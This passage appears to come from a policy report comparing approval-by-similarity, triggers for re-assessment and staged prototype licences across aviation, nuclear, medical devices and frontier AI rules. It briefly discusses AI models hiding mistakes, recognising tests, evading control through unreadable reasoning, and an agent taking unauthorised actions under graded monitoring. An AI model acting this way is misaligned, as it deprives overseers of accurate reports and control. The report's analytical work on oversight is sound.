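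The official was speaking with hindsight, and an outside review could also have missed the error. But a second team might have repeated the calculation. The company's screening could not replace that, because anyone who used the faulty design calculation would have answered the questions about malfunctions wrongly. Although the screening failed, other layers of protection kept the radiation release harmless, with an estimated public dose of 0.00005 millirem, or one two-millionth of the annual limit.

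The 2026 proposal would give operators still more freedom. They could use a numerical risk model to show that an increase in the frequency of accidents or malfunctions is minimal, and could adopt some new methods of analysis if the NRC had approved their process for validating them. The ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's independent safety advisers, says that a change could add no more than 5 in 10 million to the yearly chance of core damage, and that the total would have to stay below 1 in 10,000. A plant at half that total could make about 100 changes of the maximum size before reaching the cap, so the cap on the total is what limits how much risk can build up through small changes.

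The advisers supported the proposal overall but found little guidance on how operators should judge whether enough safety margin and backup protection remained. They recommended that the NRC audit early cases in which operators approved their own changes. They also doubted that the option for new methods would be easy to use for new reactor designs, because these designs lack operating experience and test data. But the NRC expects those designs to benefit most, since the methods used for them could improve as data arrive. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC's chairman hoped the Commission would consider a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

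Under another part of the package, later reactors of a design could follow simpler quality-assurance rules, but only if their safety equipment matched that of the first. A separate rule, described in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026), lets commercial applicants reuse test data from government demonstration reactors, though the NRC still evaluates each project's safety independently. In November the NRC announced that its advisers would concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies (*NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, Newsroom America, 2026).

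### The defence of approval by similarity

Reviewing every change in full would be very expensive. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the FDA spent an average of about $18,200 to review a 510(k) submission and about $870,000 to review an application for premarket approval. If the FDA required premarket approval for every device, it would need far more staff or would delay useful devices.

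Delay can also make products less safe. The NRC argues that the current rule discourages operators from adopting more accurate methods of analysis, because doing so may require a licence amendment. An AI developer might similarly put off fixing a weak filter if every fix meant months of review.

The overall safety records are good. The previous generation of the 737, which the FAA also approved by amending the old certificate, has one of the lowest fatal accident rates of any airliner. US nuclear operators have made their own changes for decades, and no US commercial reactor has had an accident as severe as the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. We can't use these records to separate the effect of the approval rules from that of maintenance, training and inspections, but they suggest that approval by similarity is not reckless in itself.

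The evidence on medical devices is harder to interpret. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 in which the FDA saw a risk of serious harm or death. Of these devices, 80 had come through 510(k) and 21 through premarket approval. The FDA clears roughly 3,000 devices a year through 510(k), so there was only about one serious recall for every 190 clearances. However, recalls reflect only the faults that somebody noticed.

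Full review can fail too. Boeing's 787 was a new design with a new type certificate, and the FAA wrote special conditions for its lithium-ion batteries. But authorities grounded the fleet in January 2013 after two batteries overheated, one of which caught fire. In its analysis, Boeing had not allowed for one overheating cell causing others to overheat.

### Where the analogy with AI fails

Approval by similarity depends on tracing what a change affects. Aircraft engineers have drawings, load calculations and wiring diagrams, and they know that a new seat fabric will not alter the engines. They made serious mistakes with MCAS, but investigators could later trace the failure from a sensor through the software to the tail.

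Such tracing is seldom possible inside a neural network. Nobody could have used a diagram of GPT-4o to predict the side effects that Betley and colleagues found after training it on insecure code. If a developer applied the FAA's rule to a change in weights, "areas affected by the change" could cover everything the model does, in which case the exemption for unaffected parts would be of little use.

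The exemption makes more sense for the software around a model. A developer can often show that a new billing page has no connection to the filter that blocks dangerous requests. But changes to the model's instructions should be treated like changes to its weights, as the Grok incident showed.

AI developers could use some of the nuclear screening criteria. A developer can repeat its old tests, with a set margin, to check whether a fine-tune has made known failures more common. Keeping the same grader satisfies the criterion about methods. But a nuclear engineer can argue from physics that a new valve creates no new type of accident, while an AI developer has no equivalent theory and can only search broadly for new kinds of failure and report what it found.

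AI developers have the advantage that they can run thousands of automated tests on the whole product for every version, whereas an aircraft manufacturer can't repeat all its flight tests each time it changes a part. They can also reverse a change faster. OpenAI moved its users back to an earlier GPT-4o in about a day, while a patient with a failed hip implant needs surgery. An AI version of approval by similarity could therefore rely less on tracing the effects of a change and more on retesting the complete system, with slower expert reviews reserved for changes that break an assumption. The EU already applies some of this logic to AI through its concept of a similarly safe model.

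The pace of these processes would still cause problems for AI. The FAA took about five years to approve the MAX after Boeing applied, and nuclear operators need to report their changes only once every two years. At the rate of recent Gemini releases, an AI developer that reported every two years could replace its model many times before a regulator read about the first change.

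## What AI laws and company policies require of new and updated models

The EU, California and New York require AI developers to assess their own models, document the results and inform a regulator or the public. They do not approve models before release the way the FAA approves aircraft. Each set of rules therefore has to specify which changes to a model require new work. The largest developers also have their own policies on this.

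### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure training compute.

Independent experts wrote the code of practice to help companies meet these duties. The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. A company that has not signed must still obey the Act and show compliance in some other way.

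*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, describes a full risk assessment in its safety chapter. The developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Every assessment must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. The developer must finish the assessment before it puts the model on the market, and it reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules.

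Under the code, a developer need not repeat the parts of a model's earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". The developer's report must list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for release would no longer hold. Barrett and colleagues found no such list in Google DeepMind's scheming case and recommended adding one.

### Safe reference models

The code has its own form of approval by similarity, which applies to one systemic risk at a time. The developer first needs a "safe reference model". Under Appendix 2.1, an earlier model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

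1. It went on the market before the code came out in July 2025, or the developer has completed the full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office its report.
2. The developer knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safeguards. The code takes this for granted when the developer built the model itself.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

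Under Appendix 2.2, a new model is then "similarly safe or safer" if it also meets three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The developer can disregard a negligible margin of error, or a minor gain in capability that does not materially increase the risk.
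3. No known difference in design, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The developer must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and missing information and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office.

In the earlier notation, the conditions for the reference model are supposed to establish that R₀ is acceptable, and the conditions for the new model that Δ is close to zero. The conditions for the reference model have a gap, because a model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody has assessed it under the code. Congress made a similar exception for older medical devices in 1976. The gap could matter for small, cheap models, but it matters little for new flagship models, which will outscore any model from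 early 2025 and so fail the benchmark condition.

The code seems to prevent long chains of comparisons. Samwald and colleagues write that a similarly safe model may skip or reduce parts of the full assessment. A model that skipped parts has not completed the full assessment, so on the most natural reading it can't become the reference for the next release.

A developer whose model has this status can leave out several things:

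- testing by independent outside evaluators before release, for the risk in question
- free access for outside evaluators after release, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards
- a public summary of the model's safety report
- the report update otherwise due every six months, provided the model is similarly safe for every systemic risk that the developer identified.

The developer of a model with similarly safe status still has to run its own evaluations, write the report, monitor the model in use and report serious incidents. The developer is therefore exempt mainly from outside scrutiny, even though outsiders are most likely to notice an assumption the developer overlooked. The case for the exemption is that qualified evaluators are scarce, and their time may be better used on models that differ more from their predecessors.

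If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. For example, if a company learned in January that its reference model gives far more help with cyberattacks than the tests had shown, a later model that relied on the comparison could stay on the market until July without outside evaluation. The company would probably have to update its report before then, however.

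### New designs and report updates

Developers must describe each model's architecture and training method to the AI Office in general terms, and explain how these differ from those of their other models. Measure 7.5 of the code also requires them to report anything about a model that materially changes the overall picture of systemic risk. Examples include novel architectures that substantially improve efficiency or capability, and a chain of thought that is harder for people to read. The measure covers information such as the decline in readability that OpenAI reported for Astra.

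This is a duty to inform the AI Office, and it does not prescribe any particular test. The example about architectures also does not cover a new design that performs about as well as the old one. But the example about legibility would still apply if that design makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

Measure 7.6 deals with models already on the market. A developer must update its report, on the basis of a full assessment, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. Samwald and colleagues give these examples:

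- One of the conditions that the developer listed in advance has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more inference compute.
- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
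- New findings cast doubt on the old evaluations, or much better evaluation methods have appeared.

The last example can apply even when the model has not changed, such as when a better scaffold reveals hidden abilities. If the developer deliberately changes the model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the assessment before putting the changed version on the market. In other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish.

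Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe for every identified risk. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests, such as automated evaluations, at points they set in advance, for example by time, training compute, inference compute or the number of users with access.

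### Modified models and the one-third criterion

Whether a release is a new model depends partly on who made it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and everything the same company later develops from that run counts as the same model. The Commission adopted this broad definition because techniques such as distillation, quantisation and merging weights make models hard to tell apart.

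The definition can group systems with very different designs. For example, DiffusionGemma would count as the same model as Gemma 4, which Google DeepMind based it on. The triggers for report updates still apply to versions of the same model, and the code treats each version separately when comparing a new model with a reference model.

Different rules apply when another company modifies a model. That company takes on a provider's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, the Commission uses the training compute of the modification. If C is the compute that went into the original model and M the compute that went into the modification, the criterion is

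M > C/3.

For an original model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold for a modification is 10²⁵ operations. If the modifying company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the legal threshold for that type of model instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models.

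The Commission argues that a modification of this size will probably change the model significantly, and that the original developer could not reasonably foresee the effect on systemic risk. It chose a relative threshold so that companies working with small models would not be at a disadvantage. A company that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the company must also notify the Commission and meet the duties for such models.

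The compute criterion is a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning with very little compute can break a model's safeguards. A modification that uses little compute but has a large effect on systemic risk could still meet the European Commission's underlying test, since the compute figure is only indicative. But the Commission's *General FAQ* presents the one-third figure as the condition itself and adds that most fine-tuning will fall below it. A small company that reads the FAQ would reasonably conclude that it has no duties as a provider.

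The guidelines are not binding on companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently reach the threshold, but expects the number to grow as companies use more compute for modifications.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier models", whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, though they do not have to use any.

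The California law requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report, but sets no threshold for a substantial modification. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under the law, contains no explicit definition either. The closest passage covers lighter evaluations, which OpenAI "may from time to time" run when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have materially changed.

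New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The 2026 amendments removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, with a similar duty to report on new and substantially modified models. The law now mainly requires developers to disclose evidence rather than meet a safety standard. Developers still have less time to report a safety incident in New York (72 hours) than in California (usually 15 days).

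### OpenAI's policies

OpenAI (2026) describes its older policy, the Preparedness Framework, as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer Frontier Governance Framework adapts parts of that approach to the law. The two documents define harm differently. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer framework covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

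OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report does not address. There are two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI gives examples of what the policy covers:

- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company
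- AI agents that substantially extend the frontier of capability, even if only its own staff use them
- changes in how it offers an existing model, such as publishing the weights, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply
- incremental updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

The main exemption is in a footnote. If OpenAI has found that a model is below the High threshold, versions it distils, fine-tunes or quantises from that model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

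A developer usually has to test a model to find out that it is unexpectedly capable. If OpenAI tested only the updates it suspected of being more capable, it would miss unexpected gains. Running a short set of automated tests at every release would solve most of this problem. OpenAI has such tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, but the Preparedness Framework requires them only for covered models.

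The exemption also applies to fewer models as capabilities improve. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the company's first such rating. The footnote therefore doesn't exempt a distilled or fine-tuned version of Astra, although OpenAI could reuse Astra's safeguards report if the report still applied.

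OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, decides whether the policy covers a model when this is unclear. It also recommends whether to release a covered model, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company is rewriting the framework, so these rules may soon change.

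### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relies more on a regular schedule. Under version 3.4 (July 2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it adds an analysis of how that model affects the latest report. This system replaced the trigger based on a fourfold increase in compute.

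A periodic report has to cover the combined risk from small updates, which rules that treat each release separately can miss. If Anthropic makes six small updates in five months, each may be too small to count as significant, but the next report must still cover the risk from the models as they are by then. But an update with a serious, unnoticed fault could be in use for months before the report appears.

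Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It also assesses a later version if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Like OpenAI's footnote, the rule for later versions doesn't cover an update that changes how the model behaves without making it more capable.

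### The triggers compared

| Rules | What triggers new work | What a developer can otherwise skip | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | A new model, a change that undermines the old justification, or six months for the most capable models | Outside testing and access, a public summary and the six-monthly update, if the model is similarly safe | The developer, which must justify its decision to the AI Office |
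| EU guidelines, for other companies' changes | A significant change, indicated by more than a third of the original compute | A model provider's duties | The modifying company at first, then the Commission |
| California, and New York from 2027 | A new frontier model or a substantially modified version | A new transparency report | The developer |
| OpenAI | A plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards do not address | The tests and reports for covered models | The Safety Advisory Group on coverage, and OpenAI's leadership on release |
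| Anthropic | Three to six months, or a significantly more capable model | A separate analysis for other releases | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind | A new frontier model, or a later version with materially greater capability | A further risk assessment | Google |

The developer makes the first decision under all of these rules and the final decision under the three company policies. In the EU, by contrast, a public body receives the developer's reasons and can ask for more information, such as further random samples of the model's outputs from an evaluation.

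### A cheaper distilled model

A company might distil its flagship model into a smaller one that scores lower on every capability test, and keep the smaller model on its own servers behind the same filters.

In the EU, the small model counts as a version of the flagship. The company has to describe it in the flagship's report but needs a new assessment only if the change undermines the old justification. If the flagship is a safe reference model, the small model could probably qualify as similarly safe. In California, the small model's treatment depends on how the company defines a substantial modification, and the model may fall below the compute threshold.

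OpenAI's footnote would exempt the small model if the flagship was below the High threshold. Anthropic would cover the small model in its next periodic report, and Google DeepMind would have no reason to assess it again.

This outcome makes sense if the flagship was safe because it was too weak to cause serious harm, but less sense if its safety depended on refusals, which distillation can weaken. Under the EU code, a difference in safeguards counts against the small model only if it is "known", so a company that doesn't repeat its refusal tests might never discover that the comparison fails.

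Publishing the small model's weights would change the result for OpenAI and in the EU. OpenAI gives this as an example of a change that can make old reports inapplicable, and in the EU it would be a material change in affordances. The triggers in the table for Anthropic and Google DeepMind would stay the same, because the model would be no more capable than before.

### A new architecture with equal scores

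Now suppose the company trains a model from scratch with an architecture that does more of its reasoning internally. The new model's scores match the old flagship's, but people can read less of its reasoning.

A new pretraining run creates a new model under the EU guidelines, so the company needs a full assessment and a report before release. The company might still claim that the model is similarly safe. Equal scores satisfy the benchmark condition for that claim, but the company also has to consider whether the known difference in architecture could increase the risk, and the answer may vary between risks. Less readable reasoning makes it harder to notice a model evading control, so the claim would probably fail for loss of control, and outside evaluators would have to test for that risk. For chemical weapons, the company might have a good argument that nothing relevant had changed.

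California would require a transparency report if training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The law does not require the developer to check whether the old tests still work on the new design. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would assess the model because it is a new frontier model, regardless of its architecture. Anthropic's policy would not require additional analysis for a model that is no more capable than earlier ones, although the next periodic report would have to take the change into account.

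If the company had instead converted the old flagship to the new architecture through further training, several of these triggers would be less certain. The EU would treat the result as the same model, and Google DeepMind could regard it as a later version with no material gain. But the tests would still need as much rethinking as if the company had started from scratch.

### Reporting intervals and the pace of capability

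A fixed interval between reports allows more change when capability grows faster. METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. If the trend continues, time horizons grow over t months by a factor of

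g = 2^(t/3.6).

| Interval | Where it applies | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | EU exception when a more capable model is about to appear | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | Anthropic's shortest interval | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | Anthropic's longest interval, and EU report updates | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | OpenAI's review of its Frontier Governance Framework | 10 times |

If the best model in one report has a time horizon of 10 hours, the trend implies about 18 hours after three months and 32 hours after six. If testing ended a month before publication and the next report appears six months after this one, the test results will be seven months old by then. The trend implies that time horizons grow nearly fourfold in seven months.

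These figures describe successive models, so they overstate how much an individual model changes after its assessment. They also come mainly from software tasks, and tripling the time horizon does not mean tripling the risk. Most importantly, a major new model can prompt an assessment before the next scheduled report. The EU requires one before the model's release, and Anthropic adds an analysis if the model is significantly more capable.

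The interval matters more for changes that set off no other trigger, such as a better scaffold built by customers or a series of updates that each seem too small to report. Models that a developer uses only internally are also a concern, because many of these rules take effect at release.

A developer can work backwards from its safety margin. Suppose that its case depends on the model being unable to do a certain kind of task, and that the argument would fail if time horizons grew by a factor of g. The longest safe interval between assessments is then

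t = 3.6 × log₂ g.

A 1.5-fold margin lasts about 2.1 months, which is shorter than any interval in Anthropic's policy. A twofold margin lasts 3.6 months, and a sixfold margin about nine. Companies could therefore set the next date for each risk based on how close its last result was, instead of using the same interval for every risk.

### Triggers for behaviour and design

Most of these triggers are based on capability, and few on propensity or design. This makes sense because a model needs considerable ability to cause a catastrophe, and developers can measure gains in ability with tests they already run. A model's tendencies are harder to measure, especially if it recognises that it is being tested.

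The EU code includes propensity among its reasons to update a report. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework follows the code closely but is narrower on this point. The code lets a developer skip the six-monthly update on the ground that nothing has changed only if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances are all unchanged. OpenAI's version mentions only capabilities, and requires the company to decide every six months whether to update the report. A model that had become more likely to hide its mistakes, but no better at any task, could qualify for OpenAI's exception but not the EU's. OpenAI would still have to act if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the change had undermined its justification, but it would first need to notice the change.

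The GPT-4o and Grok incidents of 2025 both involved changes in behaviour, so a trigger based on capability would probably have missed them. This is only a limited criticism of these policies, which address much more severe harms, but missing such changes could also matter for a dangerous model. Once a model is capable enough to cause severe harm, as OpenAI believes Astra is in cybersecurity, its safety depends on safeguards, monitoring and its own behaviour. A modest fall in refusals could then increase the risk more than a further gain in skill.

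A trigger based on propensity would need a numerical threshold, because "material" leaves too much room for judgement when a release is due. A developer could set the margin for a non-inferiority test against the reference model in advance, and commit to a new assessment whenever an update fails the test. For a design change, the developer could do the same with a measure of readability, such as the share of planted misbehaviour that a monitor detects from the model's written reasoning.

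## Prototype licences and staged release

A developer can reduce testing by comparing a release with an earlier model, but a new design may have no suitable earlier model. It also can't build up an operating record until people use it, so it can never qualify if a regulator requires that record before granting permission. Dropping the requirement exposes the public to an unmeasured risk.

A prototype licence avoids this deadlock. It lets a first unit operate under extra restrictions so that it can produce the evidence required for full approval. Staged approval extends the idea by starting with narrow permission and widening it in steps as each stage produces evidence. Neither scheme has to lower the safety standard. The restrictions limit how much harm an unproven system can do, so the regulator can tolerate more doubt about how often it fails.

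### The nuclear prototype rule

The US rule for unfamiliar reactors is 10 CFR 50.43(e), in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications*. It covers new commercial designs that differ significantly from the light-water reactors (the ordinary water-cooled kind) licensed before 1997, or that use passive or other innovative means to stay safe. A separate rule, 10 CFR 50.59, covers operators' changes to existing plants. An applicant under 50.43(e) has two routes to approval.

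On the first route, the applicant shows that:

- each safety feature works, based on analysis, test programmes, experience or a combination of them
- the effects of the safety features on one another are acceptable
- enough data exist to check the analytical tools in normal operation, temporary disturbances and specified accidents.

On the second route, the applicant tests a prototype plant over the same range of conditions. The NRC can then impose extra requirements on the plant's location, safety features or operation to protect the public and the staff during the tests. A separate definition in the Code of Federal Regulations describes the prototype as similar to the standard plant "in all features and size", possibly with additional safety features.

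The second and third conditions on the first route have close parallels in AI. The second addresses combined effects like those in OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o. The third concerns the tools used to predict safety, which an AI developer also has to check after changing the architecture.

NuScale took the first route. Its small reactor relies on natural circulation of water, which the company studied in an electrically heated, one-third-scale facility at Oregon State University. The NRC certified the design in 2023 without a prototype. This route can be slow and expensive. Atomic Insights' *Can prototype nuclear reactors be licensed in the US under current rules?* points out that proving a design safe is harder without a working system to check the assumptions against, and that partial test installations cost a lot without building up suppliers for a full-scale plant.

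Kairos Power chose an approach between the two routes. In December 2023 the NRC gave it a permit to build Hermes, a test reactor cooled by molten fluoride salt. Hermes is designed to produce 35 megawatts of heat and no electricity, and Kairos needs a separate licence to operate it. The company's planned commercial reactor is about nine times as powerful, so Hermes is too small to fit the definition of a prototype plant. Its data can instead support an application by the first route, provided Kairos can show that results from a small reactor apply to a large one. An AI developer that first tests a new architecture in a small model likewise has to show that the results apply to a larger one.

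Regulators can also review a design in stages. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2019) proposed that developers of advanced reactors use an existing type of approval that can cover "major portions" of a design. The developer then learns of objections before completing the rest. This makes the process more predictable, but it doesn't produce operating evidence.

### Experimental aircraft

The FAA issues experimental certificates for aircraft that do not yet meet the ordinary requirements, including those a manufacturer is flying to show compliance. The operator can't carry passengers or cargo for payment and must tell everyone on board that the aircraft is experimental. The aircraft must generally stay in an assigned area until the pilot has shown that it is controllable throughout its normal range of speeds and manoeuvres. Certificates for research and for showing compliance also expire, and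 for many years the limit was one year.

An amateur-built aircraft traditionally has to fly 25 or 40 hours in an assigned area, depending on whether the FAA has already approved its combination of engine and propeller. By the rule of three, 40 hours without a failure would put the 95% upper bound on the chance of failure per hour at 7.5%. No airline could operate on that evidence, but the FAA can accept it here because the restrictions keep most people out of danger.

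The FAA now also lets builders complete a set list of flight tests instead of the fixed number of hours. The list ensures that the pilot has tried the manoeuvres that matter, whereas 40 hours of gentle flying might miss some of them. A release stage for an AI system could likewise end when the developer has gathered specified evidence, with a minimum period to allow for problems that take time to appear.

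### A prototype licence for an AI system

Suppose that a hypothetical company has built an office agent that carries its internal state from one token to the next, so people can read little of its reasoning. The main concern is unauthorised actions, meaning those outside the user's instructions. A licence might set these stages:

| Stage | Users | What the agent can reach | Monitoring | Condition for widening |
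|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 trained testers | An isolated network | People read every record | 3,000 tasks without an unauthorised action |
| 2 | 50 businesses | Approved websites, no payments | Filters can block actions, and people read a tenth of the records | 30,000 more such tasks, and monitors find 95% of planted cases |
| 3 | 1,000 businesses | The open web, small payments | Filters can block actions, and people read a random sample | 300,000 more such tasks, and the same detection rate |

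If monitors noticed every unauthorised action, the bounds after the three stages would be about 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. The first stage doesn't rule out a rate just below 0.1%, and at that rate the second stage's 30,000 tasks would produce about 30 unauthorised actions. The company therefore has to restrict the agent so that 30 such actions would do little damage.

The general rule is

N ≤ Hn/3,

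where n is the number of uses so far without the harm, N is the number of uses in the next stage, and H is the number of harms that the regulator could tolerate in that stage if the true rate were at the 95% bound. Each stage can multiply the total number of uses by 1 + H/3. To grow from 1,000 uses to 10 million, a system needs 4 stages if H is 30, 14 stages if H is 3, and 97 stages if H is 0.3. At one stage a week, the last would take nearly two years. For a catastrophe, H has to be so small that growth by this rule would practically stop, so the licence would have to rest on an argument from inability or safeguards instead.

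The licence also needs conditions for restricting or suspending the agent's use. For example, the agent could return to the previous stage if the detection rate fell below 90%, and stop operating after any serious incident. Setting these conditions in advance matters because a company with paying customers has a strong reason to explain away a bad result. An expiry date, perhaps after six months, prevents a temporary permission from becoming permanent if nobody reviews it.

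Finally, the licence has to identify the system it covers, including the weights, the scaffold and the instructions. If an update leaves the assumptions behind the current stage intact, the company could repeat the affected tests and stay in that stage. If the update breaks any of those assumptions, the agent would go back to the stage where the company can safely gather the missing evidence. The same principle could determine where a new product starts. A fine-tuned version of an established agent might begin in the third stage, and an agent with an unfamiliar architecture in the first.

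Nobody seems to have published a proposal for an AI prototype licence that combines all these terms, though several come close. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) recommended approval gates for foundation models, modelled on the FDA's oversight of drugs and medical devices. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that a developer pause certain work when a model fails a set of evaluations, and resume only after reaching safety thresholds. *After Mythos*, from the US advocacy group ARI, calls for independent oversight before deployment, with safety cases for the most capable models. These proposals give more detail on when to hold a model back than on what it may do in the meantime.

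### Regulatory sandboxes

The EU's regulatory sandboxes have several features of a prototype licence. The AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one, alone or with other countries. In a sandbox, a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time under a public authority's supervision, following a plan that both have agreed. The plan can include testing in real conditions. The authority can suspend the test if it finds significant risks that the company can't effectively reduce.

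When a company leaves the sandbox, it gets a report on what it did and learned. Other authorities must take the report into account, which can speed up the later assessment. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines for breaking the Act, but it must still pay for harm it causes to others.

The Act also lets companies test certain high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox, normally for up to six months, which can be extended once by the same length. Participants must usually give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These conditions suit a tool that ranks job applicants, because an employer can disregard the ranking, but they suit an agent with internet access less well, because nobody can reliably undo everything it does on other people's computers.

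Joining a sandbox is voluntary, even for a system with a novel design. The scheme was designed mainly for systems with a particular use, such as hiring or credit, while the AI Office supervises the general-purpose models those systems are built on.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

A Utah pilot that began on 5 October 2026 lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. The pilot has unusually clear stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

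A record with no errors would put an upper bound on the error rate of about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. The second stage adds much stronger evidence, because an AI that makes errors in 1% of cases has a 37% chance of getting through 100 patients without one, but less than a 1% chance of getting through 500. Even so, an error rate of 0.6% would mean 60 errors among 10,000 patients. That may be acceptable for mild creams, but the same record would be weak support for letting the AI prescribe isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects.

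These bounds assume that the physician recognises every error. A physician who has just approved 80 sensible prescriptions may check the 81st less carefully, and some errors, such as mistaking another skin condition for acne, may become clear only when the treatment fails. If physicians caught 80% of errors, the bound after 100 patients would be 3.75%.

The third stage makes a change in the error rate harder to notice. If the weekly sample contained 20 cases and the error rate rose to 2%, there would be a 67% chance that a reviewer saw no errors in the first week. An update to the underlying model could cause such a rise. The 500 cases would come from the old version, so the pilot needs a rule for which updates require a return to closer review. As Becker's describes them, the stages also depend on the number of patients. A full set of criteria would include how many errors, and of what kind,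 would delay the next stage.

### From GPT-2 to Claude Fable 5

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. In February it announced the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

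The delay produced some evidence. OpenAI reported in *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019) that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Researchers at Cornell University had found that people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version. OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text. But it had not said in advance which results would allow or prevent the next release. In February it had promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months.

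Anthropic restricted the first stage of Claude Mythos Preview's release in April 2026 to give defenders a head start. The company cited a leap in the model's hacking ability and gave access to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme. ARI counts dozens of participants, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and Cisco, who were to find and fix flaws in widely used software. An outside review by Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

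On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. The US government placed export controls on Fable to delay its deployment, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

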